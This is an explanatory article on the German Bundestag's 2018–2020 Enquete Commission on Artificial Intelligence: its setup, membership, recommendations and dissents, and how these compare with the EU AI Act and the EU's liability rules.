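# The German Bundestag's Enquete Commission on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2020): its final report and what came of it

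## How the commission was set up and how it worked

The Enquete Commission on Artificial Intelligence was a temporary body of the Bundestag, the German federal parliament, which met from September 2018 to October 2020. It had 38 members, half of them members of parliament and half outside experts. Their task was to study what artificial intelligence (AI) does to the economy, society and the environment, and to recommend action to lawmakers. Their final report runs to about 800 pages and appeared on 28 October 2020 as Drucksache 19/23700. (A Drucksache is a numbered official document of the Bundestag; the first number stands for the electoral term, here the nineteenth, from 2017 to 2021.)

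The Bundestag uses Enquete commissions, or study commissions, to examine subjects too broad for a single standing committee. Its rules of procedure allow it to set one up to prepare decisions on large and important matters, and require it to do so if a quarter of its members ask. Outside experts sit on the commission as members, whereas ordinary committees only hear them as guests. The commission can take evidence, debate and write recommendations, but it cannot pass laws, bind the government or, unlike a committee of inquiry, compel witnesses. Its influence depends on whether the government or parliament later takes up its recommendations.

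### The motion, the vote and the mandate

The governing coalition of CDU/CSU (the Christian Democrats and their Bavarian sister party) and SPD (the Social Democrats) proposed the commission. In a May 2018 resolution published by the CSU-Landesgruppe (2018), the two parliamentary groups argued that Germany had strong companies and extensive knowledge, and should now take the lead in AI innovation. They announced a commission on "social responsibility and economic potential". By June the title had changed to "economic, social and ecological potential". Anna Christmann of the Greens, whose group did not sign the motion, said she voted in favour because the brief had been widened, which she credited to good talks across party lines.

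The Bundestag set up the commission on 28 June 2018, the date of the debate and vote in the stenographic record, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Plenarprotokoll 19/42* (2018). The motion came from four parliamentary groups (CDU/CSU, SPD, the liberal FDP and the left-wing Die Linke). In its English summary of the final report, the German Bundestag (2020) gives the founding date as 26 June, but this is almost certainly the date of the motion, Drucksache 19/2978. The next document in the numbering, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Einsetzung einer Enquete-Kommission „Berufliche Bildung in der digitalen Arbeitswelt“* (2018), is a motion by the same four groups for a second commission, on vocational training, and is dated 26 June.

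All groups voted for it, including the right-wing AfD, whose speaker Marc Jongen complained that nobody had asked his group to sign. Tankred Schipanski (CDU/CSU) replied that everyone had been asked. The speakers' reasons overlapped a good deal. Nadine Schön (CDU/CSU) pointed to American corporations and to China, which in her view was developing AI based on quite different values, and wanted Germany to shape the technology and not merely apply it. Daniela Kolbe (SPD), who later chaired the commission, spoke about autonomous weapons, software in Pennsylvania that estimates whether an offender will reoffend, and whether people in need of care have a right to human touch.

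Several speakers doubted that a commission would change much. Martin Hebner (AfD), who had worked on an AI project at a financial services company, asked what was left to define when business was already using the technology, and called the exercise occupational therapy. Petra Sitte (Die Linke) hoped that the results would not be filed away and forgotten. Mario Mieruch, who belonged to no parliamentary group, cited an earlier Enquete commission on the internet and digital society. It had finished five years before, and its experts were still complaining that almost none of its proposals had led to political decisions.

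The commission's mandate was to reach a common understanding of the technologies, investigate their present and future effects on different areas of society, and jointly develop recommendations for lawmakers. It had about two years, and its report was due after the summer of 2020.

Other bodies were working on AI at the same time. The federal government adopted a national AI strategy in November 2018, two months after the commission's first meeting, and planned to spend 3 billion euros on AI by 2025. In 2019 the Data Ethics Commission, a separate expert body appointed by the government, proposed sorting algorithmic systems into risk classes, an idea that later divided the Enquete commission. The European Commission published its White Paper on AI on 19 February 2020. The coalition groups responded on 8 September, seven weeks before the Enquete commission reported, with the motion *Zukunftstechnologie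 Künstliche Intelligenz als Erfolgsfaktor für ein starkes und innovatives Europa* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2020).

Christmann had foreseen part of this problem, warning in the founding debate that the commission must not become a fig leaf for postponing measures already announced. Schipanski saw no harm in the overlap. The government would present its strategy in the autumn and hold a digital summit on it in December, he said, and the commission could use the summit's results in its work. On his account, the commission would learn from the government's plans at least as much as it shaped them.

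### Who sat on the commission

The 19 parliamentary seats went to the groups in proportion to their size: seven to CDU/CSU, four to the SPD, and two each to the AfD, the FDP, Die Linke and the Greens. Each group also nominated as many experts as it had members of parliament on the commission, as a count of the names in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Besetzung der Projektgruppen der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* (2020) confirms. The two coalition partners supplied 22 of the 38 members.

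The parliamentary groups chose experts from a range of backgrounds. The SPD sent Sami Haddadin, a robotics researcher at the Technical University of Munich; Lothar Schröder, from the executive board of the trade union ver.di; Lena-Sophie Müller of D21, a network for the digital society; and Jan Kuhlen, a lawyer from D64, an association concerned with digital progress (SPD-Bundestagsfraktion, *SPD stellt Sachverständige für Enquete Kommission "Künstliche Intelligenz" vor*, 2018). CDU/CSU chose Susanne Dehmel of Bitkom, the digital industry's trade association, and the Greens chose Stefan Heumann of the think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung.

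The commission first met on 27 September 2018, and the Bundestag's president, Wolfgang Schäuble, attended, according to the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Bundestag setzt Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz ein* (2018). Kolbe chaired the full commission and was also an ordinary member of its health group. In June she had told the Bundestag that she was fond of Enquete commissions because they argue from science, look for consensus and try to work across party lines, all of which she often missed in current politics.

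### What the members meant by AI

The members needed a shared vocabulary before they could divide up the work. They found the term "AI" awkward because it was emotionally loaded and could raise exaggerated hopes and fears. They deliberately agreed on a description instead of a formal definition.

The report describes AI systems as hardware or software that people design to solve complex problems, in passages reprinted by Schröder and Röspel (2020), two SPD-nominated members who compiled a selection of the report for trade unionists. These systems take in data, process and analyse it, and respond with suitable behaviour. A *learning* system starts from a configuration that people give it, then learns from data how to carry out its task and keeps adapting the way it works.

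The report concentrates on learning systems and then uses "AI system" as a synonym for them. The term therefore doesn't cover software that applies hand-written rules, such as a classical expert system, even where that software makes decisions about people. The report's phrase about continuous adaptation, taken literally, fits only some machine learning, because developers often train a system once and then run it unchanged. The report covers "weak" AI, meaning systems for particular tasks that were already in use or realistic within a few years, because the commission thought AI with human abilities very unlikely in the short or medium term.

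### Six project groups and a general report

Six project groups did most of the detailed work, and each wrote its own part of the report. Three met in the first phase and three in the second. Each parliamentary group chaired one project group.

| Project group | Phase | Chair |
|---|---|---|
| Business | February to September 2019 | Ronja Kemmer (CDU/CSU) |
| State | February to September 2019 | Anke Domscheit-Berg (Die Linke) |
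| Health | February to September 2019 | Anna Christmann (Greens) |
| Work, education and research | October 2019 to mid-2020 | René Röspel (SPD) |
| Mobility | October 2019 to mid-2020 | Daniela Kluckert (FDP) |
| Media | October 2019 to mid-2020 | Joana Cotar (AfD) |

The project group chairs were spread more evenly among the parties than the votes were. Each project group had 13 full members, both politicians and experts: five from CDU/CSU, three from the SPD, two from the AfD and one from each of the other three parties. If the eight members from the governing coalition of CDU/CSU and SPD voted together, they could outvote the other five.

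The groups organised their work differently. Members of the business group disagreed about AI at the outset. Some saw it chiefly as a source of productivity and a better life, while others feared that it would deepen injustices digitisation had already produced. They also could not agree on whether an AI system is neutral in its values. Studies supported both outlooks, and there were no generally accepted data to settle the matter. The group therefore started by taking stock and setting a common goal for 2030. It then went through scenarios for start-ups, medium-sized firms and large corporations, and analysed strengths and weaknesses before making recommendations. The state group split into three working groups, on public administration, on smart cities and open data, and on security. The health group examined examples such as early diagnosis and nursing, and selected ten recommendations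 to put at the front of its report.

In the summary published by the Bundestag, the group on work, education and research said its phase had been too short for such a central subject. It had only been able to touch on the future of the social security system and suggested that another body take it up. Röspel, who chaired the group, had told the Bundestag in 2018 that two years were very short and that the commission would probably not get to the largest question, which was what standing society gives human beings alongside intelligent machines.

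After the specialist discussions, the full commission identified themes common to all the fields and combined them in the general report (*Mantelbericht*), which covers data, discrimination and risk, law, ethics, society, sustainability and research. The printed version begins with the general report, followed by the six project group reports, each with its own recommendations, so advice on a single topic, such as data, may appear in several places. Schröder and Röspel count 94 meetings of the commission and its project groups, and concede that the result is almost impossible to survey, which is why they made their selection.

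### The public's part, and the pandemic

The sharpest dispute at the founding was over whether the commission should meet in public. The Greens moved an amendment, Drucksache 19/3016, to make all of its meetings public. Christmann argued that people would trust the technology only if they were informed and involved. Her colleague Dieter Janecek cited France, where he said the government had held more than 200 local events on AI. Die Linke, the AfD and one member of the FDP voted with the Greens, but the CDU/CSU and SPD voted the amendment down, Lisa Brüßler reported in the weekly *Das Parlament*.

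The commission opened parts of some sessions to the public. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Die 11. Sitzung der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* (2019) lists the meeting of 3 June 2019 as "partly public", with an open expert discussion on AI and ethics. The commission also published online the presentations that experts gave at its meetings. In spring 2020 it set up a digital platform where citizens could talk to each other and to the members. The groups on business, the state and health had finished about half a year earlier, so citizens' comments could influence the work on those subjects only during the final editing.

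When the pandemic began, the project groups moved to video conferences, and the full commission met online or in hybrid form. Planned focus groups and a delegation trip to Russia and Finland did not take place. Janecek had recommended Finland's AI course for the general population to his colleagues in 2018. The pandemic also led the members to add a chapter on AI and the coronavirus to the general report.

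The commission's interim results came out in two batches. The Deutscher Bundestag's summary for the business group is dated 18 December 2019, when the first batch was ready. The three summaries in the second batch, on work, mobility and the media, are dated 7 September 2020, but the commission released them only on Friday, 25 September, according to the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Arbeit mit KI und trotz KI* (2020). The public presentation was the following Monday, 28 September. The programme, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Mit Künstlicher Intelligenz jetzt Zukunft gemeinsam gestalten!* (2020), listed a two-and-a-half-hour livestream with three expert panels and closing remarks from all six parliamentary groups. Viewers could send in questions, but even the short versions of the second batch had been public for only a weekend.

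### How members recorded their dissent

Members of an Enquete commission try to reach agreement but do not have to. Those who reject a passage or want to add to it can write a dissenting opinion (*Sondervotum*), which appears in the final report under their names. The AI commission's report contains 71 dissenting opinions and six replies.

None of these appeared in the interim summaries. The summaries for business and for work each carry a note that they give the majority position in the project group and that dissenting opinions would come only with the final report. Some disagreement still appeared in the footnotes. In the business group, a minority held that the state should fund only AI that serves the common good, and the SPD, a coalition party, joined the opposition Greens in putting on record that they did not regard the protection of personal data as an obstacle.

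CDU/CSU, the largest group, wrote dissenting opinions too. One concerns the chapter on data in the report's summary and the legal recommendations in the general report. Eight members of parliament signed it, as did six of the seven experts CDU/CSU had nominated. On this question at least, those six sided with the politicians who had chosen them, which is slightly at odds with Kolbe's description of a body that argues from science and across party lines. The figure of 71 is a count of statements, not rejected recommendations, and an opinion that asks for one more sentence counts the same as one that disputes a whole chapter.

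Kolbe handed the report to Schäuble on 28 October 2020. The official photograph, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Übergabe von Berichten* (2020), shows her with members from all six parliamentary groups and with Dehmel and Heumann, who represented the experts.

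## What the report recommended on data, work, media and the state, and who dissented

The commission's members shared the premise that AI should be "human-centred", meaning that its applications should serve human well-being and dignity, benefit society, and preserve people's control over how they live and act. They also expected this approach to pay off commercially, because people who keep control are more likely to trust AI, and without that trust AI would be neither accepted nor economically successful. They believed that only a successful "AI made in Europe" would keep systems built on other values from shaping German society. Germany had little chance of achieving this alone, according to the Bundestag's English summary of the report. Many of the central recommendations therefore call for European action on computing infrastructure, research, data and regulation.

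This premise is so broad that it commits nobody to very much. The general report bases its ethical framework on terms that recur in AI ethics guidelines, and cites a study of 84 such documents that found transparency in 73, fairness in 68 and solidarity in six. The members disagreed when they turned the premise into advice for particular fields. René Röspel said in the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Künstliche Intelligenz ist die nächste Stufe der Digitalisierung* (2020) that they had debated, analysed and sometimes argued.

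The summary groups selected recommendations into seven chapters, and its footnotes record dissenting opinions on three of them. CDU/CSU dissented on data and on "people and society", the chapter that includes the media, and Die Linke dissented on business and work. The SPD, the FDP, the Greens and the AfD did not dissent from any of the summary's chapters, so any dissents they wrote concern other parts of the report. The footnotes list the signatories and disputed chapters but not the arguments, though the two chapters CDU/CSU disputed, taken together, give a fairly good idea of what it objected to.

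### Data

The commission's members thought that too much of the data needed to train learning systems was out of reach. Research projects often lacked the money to make their data available to others. Companies that wanted to pool data feared breaking competition law, while the large platforms could draw on vast stocks of their own. The commission recommended trust centres, through which companies could securely share data that was anonymised or did not concern individuals. It also suggested data cooperatives for small and medium-sized firms.

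The members wanted lawmakers to develop open data laws further because these vary widely between the federal government, the German states and the EU. They hoped for an alternative to Chinese and American data policy. In their view, state security and control drove policy in China, and the interests of large internet platforms heavily influenced it in the United States.

The health group gave the most detailed plan, in passages reprinted by Schröder and Röspel. Patients should be able to release their data for research voluntarily, decide how much to release, and change their minds later. Decentralised trust centres would first anonymise or pseudonymise the data. A national register, or a network of registers, would then hold the data and open them to researchers under high security standards. (Pseudonymised data carry a code in place of a name, so an authorised body can still trace them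 to the patient.)

The group saw some advantages in pseudonyms. If a study finds something that matters to a patient, somebody has to be able to tell that patient, which is normally impossible once the data can no longer be linked to them. Full anonymity is also hard to guarantee for genetic data or for records combined from many sources. A patient who releases genetic data also reveals something about relatives, a problem that consent does not solve.

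All of this depended on changes to law and hospital budgets. Sixteen state data protection laws and sixteen state hospital laws applied to medical data, on top of federal rules, and the group wanted a joint federal-state working party to harmonise them. Many medical institutions still did not keep digital records. German hospitals spent about 1.5 to 1.7 percent of their budgets on IT, compared with about 4 percent in the Netherlands, Austria and Switzerland, and the group recommended raising the German share to 4 percent.

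The commission wanted to keep the balance it thought the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) had struck between data protection and innovation. It recommended codes of conduct and certification to help clarify how the GDPR applies to AI systems. These voluntary commitments would be evaluated after five years, and lawmakers would replace them with legislation if they had not worked. The commission also asked for a review of whether deliberately tracing anonymised data back to individuals should become a criminal offence.

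The CDU/CSU dissent seems to concern these last proposals. It disputes the summary's chapter on data and the general report's legal recommendations, which overlap only in their advice on the GDPR and de-anonymisation. The summary's passages on data sharing, open data and health come from other chapters, which this dissent does not mention. The signatories may have wanted looser data protection, or they may have disliked the prospect of legislation after five years or a new criminal offence.

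### Research, business and work

The members thought that Europe as a whole could match the United States and China in AI research, but that Germany was far behind in cutting-edge research, partly because of pay and research conditions. They recommended far more funding, provided jointly with other European states, and a permanent place for basic AI research in universities. The report cites an estimate that training one very large neural network could emit over 300 tonnes of CO2. The commission wanted better data on AI's energy use, more money for energy-efficient IT, and a "Sustainable AI" brand for applications that use little energy and few resources.

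Only 6 percent of German companies used AI in 2020, according to the Bundestag's *Projektgruppe „KI und Arbeit, Bildung, Forschung“* (2020). The commission put much of its hope in start-ups, recommending public funding for their growth phase and easier routes for researchers to found companies. It also wanted public authorities to buy more from German start-ups, with less paperwork and faster decisions. To steer these measures, it proposed a central AI body with the power to issue instructions, supported by better data on the economic effects.

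The commission also proposed "moonshots", ambitious publicly funded projects that would benefit society but that the market does not yet reward. In its picture of 2030, the business group imagined Germany being proud of two of them, one for smooth simultaneous translation and one for longer, healthier lives through targeted diagnosis and treatment.

The most detailed recommendation on work concerns co-determination, the legal right of works councils to take part in certain employer decisions. A works council already had a say when an employer introduced or used technical devices meant to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The work group argued that this right suited machines that stay the same for years after installation. A learning system can change while it is running, so an agreement made when it is introduced may soon be out of date.

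The group therefore wanted works councils involved from when an employer sets a system's purpose through its later modifications, whether or not the system uses personal data. It also wanted them to have influence over workload, a right to initiate training, and easy access to outside experts at the employer's or the public's expense. The argument is weaker for systems that stop learning before they go into use, although an employer can put those to new uses too.

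The group could cite a 2019 survey by the trade union ver.di, in which 9 percent of employee representatives said they were fully involved in planning AI at their company and another 23 percent said they were partly involved. To address the worry that more consultation would slow companies down, the group suggested that employers and works councils settle recurring questions, such as data protection and transparency, in one framework agreement. They would then need only a short separate agreement for each new application.

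The report recommended that humans continue to make personnel decisions. Most employees probably agreed, since in a survey the report cited, 53 percent of working people would accept a computer's autonomous decision in a spelling check, but only 6 percent would accept one in the first selection of job applicants.

The members left most questions about social security open and recommended that an expert commission examine them in the next electoral term, including whether the law could define which platform workers need social insurance. In the work group's vision for 2030, productivity gains from AI help finance social insurance alongside contributions from wages. A levy on value added would be one way to collect this money, but the report records that the Enquete Commission's members disagreed about it.

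Petra Sitte, Jessica Tatti and the expert Florian Butollo signed Die Linke's dissent on these recommendations. Tatti and Butollo had represented the party in the business group, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's list of members. The dissent refers only to the summary's chapter on business and work, not to the two project group reports behind it. The three may therefore have objected to what the summary included or left out. The summary omits the dispute over the levy and covers competitiveness and start-ups at length before employees.

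### A trade unionist's scorecard

Lothar Schröder, the ver.di expert nominated by the SPD, compared the report with 21 demands his union had made on AI. He found agreement on 15, partial agreement on four and none on two, according to a table he and Röspel published in November 2020.

The reds are state-funded part-time training and the protection of whistleblowers. The yellows are:

- a fair distribution of work
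- social insurance to which platform operators also contribute
- a legal right to lifelong training
- a special data protection law for employees

Data protection commissioners and trade unions had been asking for specific legislation on employee data since 1984, as the report itself notes.

Schröder was a member of the commission and presented the table as his own view. He gave a green mark to the demand that anyone using a chatbot must always make this clear, and the general report does recommend simple labels for chatbots. He also gave one to the demand that AI must create more jobs than it destroys. The work group's vision for 2030 includes exactly this outcome, but its chapter on the labour market says that there is little evidence on the effects of AI and leaves open whether new jobs would make up for losses in office and other cognitive work. The second green mark can therefore mean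 only that the commission shared the union's hope.

The demand for a binding check of dangers before any use of AI also has a green rating in the table, although the general report wanted to limit requirements to high-risk applications. The table is much more reliable on what the union did not get than on what it did, though the green ratings for early involvement and support for works councils rest on detailed recommendations. Röspel, who had chaired the group on work, could fairly claim some success for the SPD parliamentary group, which had insisted in September that "good work" must remain secure in the age of AI.

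### Media

The media group wanted limits on political microtargeting, which uses data about people's behaviour to choose which political advertising to show them. It thought that the law should restrict which behavioural data anyone may use for this, and that voluntary promises by platforms were not enough. The limits would bind both the advertisers who choose an audience and the platforms that use AI to select who sees an advertisement. The group recommended them as a precaution, before there was enough evidence of how microtargeting affects voting, and it listed research on that question among the most urgent tasks.

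Its advice on upload filters rests on a distinction between recognising a work and judging whether its use is legal. Software can tell whether an uploaded video contains part of a known film, even if someone has mirrored the picture or added noise. The Bundestag's summary for the media group calls this problem largely solved. But the same excerpt may infringe copyright in one video and be legal in another, where the uploader has a licence or is quoting it.

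Hate speech raises a similar difficulty, because filters can easily misclassify irony, parody or quotation. The commission therefore wanted people to decide wherever context matters, though filters could sort the material first. It wanted to limit automatic deletion to content that would have to be blocked in any context. The subject was sensitive at the time because a 2019 EU copyright directive already obliged platforms to act against unlicensed uploads.

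The group also recommended consistent labels for texts written by AI, an independent body to help check whether recordings are genuine, and access to the large platforms' data for researchers, journalists and regulators. To preserve media diversity, it proposed changes to competition law and, "where appropriate", a digital tax. The final report's summary is firmer, calling a tax on the AI-based services of platforms and social media a useful instrument because these services give their owners a disproportionate share of the advertising market.

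The CDU/CSU dissented, almost certainly because of the digital tax. Its dissent refers to the summary's chapter on people and society and the recommendations on media markets, but not to the sections on microtargeting and upload filters. The eight members of parliament and four of the six experts who had signed the dissent on data also signed this one. The other two experts, Alexander Filipović and Jörg Müller-Lietzkow, did not.

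Susanne Dehmel of the digital industry association Bitkom signed both. Bitkom nevertheless welcomed the report as a whole. On the day of publication, its president, Achim Berg, called the report a mammoth work and a lasting work of reference (Bitkom 2020).

Hoffmann (2020), in *Nicht besonders clever*, an article in the weekly *Jungle World*, concluded that the commission had found no convincing answers to the questions raised by programs that compose articles and algorithms that influence what readers see. This criticism is partly fair. The media group mainly asked for more research on filter bubbles, social bots and microtargeting, and experts had given it very different assessments of social bots. But it had made definite proposals on labelling, filters and access to data.

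The report describes automated journalism as programs that insert weather data or sports results into stock phrases. Such programs would not count as AI under the commission's own focus on learning systems. The description was outdated within a few years, when language models could write without such templates.

### The state and autonomous weapons

The state group held that public authorities have a special duty of care because they can grant or refuse people things they depend on. It recommended regular checks for discrimination wherever an AI system helps decide matters such as access to social benefits. The checks should cover both the system's result and the official's final decision, because a fair recommendation can still lead to an unfair outcome if officials follow it in some cases and overrule it in others. Nobody knew how often officials overruled such systems, so the commission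 wanted research on this.

The general report goes further and rules out opaque systems for some decisions. It bases this on the German constitution, under which people must be able to challenge acts of the state in court. Many laws give officials discretion, and a court can review how they used it only if it knows the considerations behind the decision. Neural networks and other learning systems did not yet reveal such considerations, and until they do, authorities cannot use them to make discretionary decisions. At the time, a computer could decide alone only where a statute expressly allowed it and prescribed a fixed result once certain conditions were met.

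Systems that only advise an official are a harder case. German law did not regulate them, and according to the general report, the need for legislation depends on how officials behave in practice. If officials nearly always follow the system's recommendation, the recommendation may burden the citizen, and the authority would need a legal basis for using the system.

The state group agreed on less about lethal autonomous weapons than the summary suggests. Its members wanted the international community to outlaw (*ächten*) these weapons, which select and attack targets without human control, but they disagreed about whether governments should negotiate towards a ban. *Ächten* can also mean "condemn", which probably helped the members to agree on the word. The lack of a generally accepted definition of such weapons made the discussion harder.

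In the English summary, the commission nevertheless recommends that the federal government work towards a worldwide ban while keeping as many states as possible involved. "Ban" may be the translator's word for *Ächtung*. Schröder rated ver.di's demand for a ban on autonomous weapons green.

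## The dispute over risk rules, and what the EU AI Act decided

For civilian AI, the members found it hardest to agree on how lawmakers should decide which systems need strict rules. In October 2019, the Data Ethics Commission had proposed five levels of "criticality", rising with the likelihood and severity of the harm a system could do. The lowest level would carry no special duties. The second would require transparency and published risk assessments, the third approval before use, the fourth continuous supervision, and the fifth a full or partial ban.

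The Enquete commission did not endorse this scheme. In its English summary, the German Bundestag calls the "general and ex ante categorisation" of AI systems (sorting them before anyone uses them) "controversial", but does not say who took which side.

One argument for fixed risk classes is that someone refused a loan or a job may never learn that software screened them out, and a court cannot correct a mistake that nobody brings before it. Duties that apply before a system goes into use do not depend on the victim noticing the mistake. Fixed classes also let developers know early what the law will require, and they cover uses that fall between existing laws.

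Opponents could reply that risk comes from how people use software, not from the software itself, as the coalition argued in its September 2020 motion on the EU White Paper. According to the motion, the same application can create different risks in different uses, even within one sector, and nobody can fully predict what data a learning system will meet after its test phase. A risk class assigned in advance may therefore soon be wrong. Medicine and road traffic already had their own approval rules and duties of care, which a general AI law might duplicate or contradict. The project group on work similarly thought AI was developing too fast, and in too many directions, for lawmakers to foresee every requirement, and wanted them to concentrate on basic conditions, according to the Bundestag's summary of the group's results.

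The two positions are closer than they look. The Data Ethics Commission also judged a system in its context of use, and it expected sector-specific law to supplement its general scheme. Limiting rules to high-risk uses also requires deciding which uses those are, which is already a classification with two classes. The two sides probably disagreed mainly about whether the legislature should draw up the classes once for the whole economy or the authorities in each field should judge the risks as they arise.

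The commission did want risk classes for the state's own systems. In passages reprinted by Schröder and Röspel, the state group recommended a risk classification for every learning system that public authorities use. The class would determine how transparent and traceable the system must be. If an error could cause more than trivial harm, the authority would have to disclose the data behind the system, the type and quality of its input, and the criteria for judging its quality. Officials who used the system to make decisions would need training in the statistical nature of its results. Federal agencies later failed to put such classes into practice.

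### The compromise and the Act

The general report's chapter on risk sets out what the members could agree on. They wanted Germany to help turn the EU White Paper into a uniform European strategy, with certification, approval procedures and voluntary commitments among the possible tools. They opposed placing AI under blanket suspicion (*Pauschalverdacht*) and wanted requirements to apply only to high-risk uses. In each use, the transparency required of a system would depend on its "criticality", a term closely associated with the Data Ethics Commission.

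Lawmakers would review the existing rules for each sector and add to them where AI created additional risks. Under this approach, known as sectoral supervision, the authorities that already know a field would do most of the enforcing. The commission also wanted technical standards and a legal basis for "sandboxes", in which researchers and companies can test AI in real conditions. The business group suggested an international classification for AI products modelled on the energy label for household appliances, a mild form of the classes that other members disliked.

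The AI Act (European Parliament and Council, *Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, 2024) settled the dispute mostly in favour of fixed classes. It has four levels: prohibited uses, high-risk systems, systems with transparency duties, and systems with minimal or no risk.

| Subject | Enquete commission, 2020 | AI Act as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Uniform rules across the EU | A regulation that applies directly in every member state |
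| Risk classes | Disputed in general, recommended for public authorities | Four levels for private and public systems |
| Strict duties | High-risk uses only | Mainly high-risk uses, with separate duties for general-purpose models |
| Supervision | Mainly existing sectoral authorities | Existing authorities for regulated products and finance, other national authorities elsewhere, the European Commission for general-purpose models |
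| Standards | A way to bring products to market and make systems traceable | Compliance with harmonised EU standards creates a presumption of compliance with the law |
| Sandboxes | A legal framework for testing | At least one in each member state |

The supporters of sector-by-sector rules got part of what they wanted. A system can count as high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs an independent check under EU law, as many medical devices do. For these products, the Act largely builds on sectoral law and the authorities that enforce it. A system can also count as high-risk because it serves a purpose listed in an annex, which covers education, employment, credit scoring, social benefits, policing and migration, among others. The annex applies a single risk class across sectors, which the opponents of general classes wanted to avoid, although it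 lists uses and not technologies.

The Act's prohibitions go further than the commission did. The Act bans social scoring, certain kinds of manipulation, and the untargeted collection of facial images from the internet to build recognition databases, among other things. The commission's summary contains no such list for civilian AI. In the work group's vision for 2030, control through social scoring is no longer acceptable anywhere in the world, but this was not a proposal for a law. Autonomous weapons fall outside the Act, which does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes.

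The AI Act's labelling rules match the commission's recommendations more closely. People must be told when they are dealing with a chatbot unless this is obvious, and providers of systems that generate text, images or sound must mark the output in a machine-readable way. These duties apply even to systems that are not high-risk, which departs from the general report's rule but is consistent with its separate advice on labelling chatbots.

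Fixed risk classes have not yet brought all the clarity their supporters hoped for. *Risky Business Safe Bets*, the appliedAI Institute for Europe's study of 628 German AI start-ups, found that nobody could yet reliably say what share of German AI uses falls into each of the four risk levels. The institute had a language model classify each company's riskiest use, then checked every result by hand.

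### Software that ranks job applicants

Suppose a company buys a program that reads job applications and ranks the applicants. Under the commission's approach, a human would still have to decide whom to hire. German law already applied to the program in 2020. The General Equal Treatment Act forbids discrimination on grounds such as sex, age or ethnic origin, the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions, and a works council may have a say in how the employer uses the software.

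Recruitment has no sectoral authority like those for medical devices or banks. A data protection authority can examine how the company handles applicants' data, but nobody has to approve the software or test whether it ranks women below equally qualified men. A woman who suspects that it does must usually make a claim within two months of her rejection, and she may not know that a program ranked her. The general report would have allowed lawmakers to close this gap if they judged the use high-risk, but it did not specify which authority should then enforce the rules.

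The AI Act puts recruitment software on its high-risk list. A provider can escape the class if the program performs only a narrow procedural task, for example, but not if it profiles people, and a program that ranks applicants nearly always does. Before selling it, the provider must:

- identify and reduce the risks, and check the training data for bias
- document how the program works and make it keep logs
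- design it so that a person can oversee it and disregard its output
- assess whether it meets the requirements and register it in an EU database

The employer must assign competent people to oversee the program, tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help make decisions about them, and inform employees and their representatives before using such a system on staff. Applicants can ask for an explanation of the program's role in a decision that significantly affects them.

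This is much more than the law offered them in 2020, but it still has weak points. The provider normally carries out the assessment itself, without an outside auditor. The Act also requires human oversight but not a human decision, so the commission's rule on personnel decisions is stricter in its wording. However, a manager who approved every ranking without reading it would comply with that wording and defeat the rule's purpose. The state group had noticed the same problem in public offices.

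The example favours fixed classes because it concerns a field without a specialised regulator. AI in a medical scanner would better support the case against them. The scanner's manufacturer already has to satisfy an independent testing body, and further requirements may add more paperwork than safety.

### Liability

The commission thought existing liability law was fundamentally suited to AI and saw no urgent need for new provisions. It recognized, however, that someone harmed by a learning system might be unable to prove what went wrong inside it, so it wanted technical standards to make such systems' processes traceable. The health group was less sure that the law was sufficient and asked for a search for legal gaps in its own field.

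The coalition groups had gone further in their September motion. They too saw no reason to rewrite liability law as a whole, but they wanted operators of high-risk systems to be liable, without proof of fault, for any damage the AI caused, as vehicle keepers are under German law. They also noted that product liability law was based on when a product came onto the market, while AI can change later through updates or learning.

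The European Commission initially chose to legislate. In September 2022 it proposed an AI liability directive that would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the harmful output. The European Commission gave discrimination in recruitment as one example. The member states and the European Parliament did not agree on the text, and the European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

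The revised Product Liability Directive did become law in 2024, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. It treats software, including AI, as a product. It also covers defects that arise after sale through updates or learning under the manufacturer's control, and it makes proof easier in technically very complex cases. But it compensates only for injury, property damage and data loss, not for discrimination, so the rejected applicant could not claim under it.

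The EU has no separate liability law for AI, so the commission was right in that respect. But legislators thought ordinary product liability needed a substantial revision, which the coalition's motion anticipated better than the Enquete report did.

### Whether the report influenced the Act

Several of the Enquete commission's recommendations match the Act, but the commission had little opportunity to influence it. The European Commission's *Weißbuch zur Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2020), published on 19 February, had already proposed European rules focused on high-risk AI. The public consultation on it closed in June, and the German government sent comments at about the same time. The Enquete commission did not report until 28 October. The European Commission's proposal for the AI Act, *Gesetz über künstliche Intelligenz* (2021), followed less than six months later, in April.

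No position paper on the Act from the European Commission, the Council or the German government is known to cite the report. This is weak evidence that the report had no influence, because officials read documents that they do not cite. The White Paper, however, names the Data Ethics Commission and describes its five-level scheme. If German advice helped to put risk classes into the Act, it more likely came from the Data Ethics Commission, whose scheme the Enquete members could not agree to support.

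If the Enquete commission influenced the AI Act, it most plausibly did so through the coalition's motion. The White Paper had distinguished only between high-risk and other AI. The CDU/CSU and SPD wanted a review of whether two levels were enough, and asked that it consider the recommendations of both commissions. The April 2021 proposal for the Act did have more than two levels. But the Enquete commission had no agreed position on general risk classes to contribute, and the motion was finished before the commission's report.

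In the same motion, the coalition was sceptical about a central EU authority for AI and preferred closer cooperation between existing regulators. The Act instead gave the European Commission, through its AI Office, responsibility for supervising general-purpose models.

Former members of the Enquete commission could still try to influence the negotiations later. In 2023, when the final talks between the EU institutions had begun, Petra Sitte of Die Linke, who had signed her party's dissent, was among those who questioned the Bundesregierung (federal government) about its positions. This shows that she was still interested in the subject, but not that the commission's report shaped the outcome.

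### General-purpose models

The report has no counterpart to a large part of the Act, the rules for general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. A single model of this kind can write, program, translate or screen applications. The Act requires providers to document their models, give information to companies that build on them, publish a summary of the training content and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Providers of the most powerful models must also test them for systemic risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. A model is presumed to fall under these stricter rules if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

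The gap arose because the commission forecast that human-level AI was not coming soon, and so studied only systems in or near use. It wrote that no existing AI system came anywhere near human abilities, and that researchers disagreed about how close such systems could ever get.

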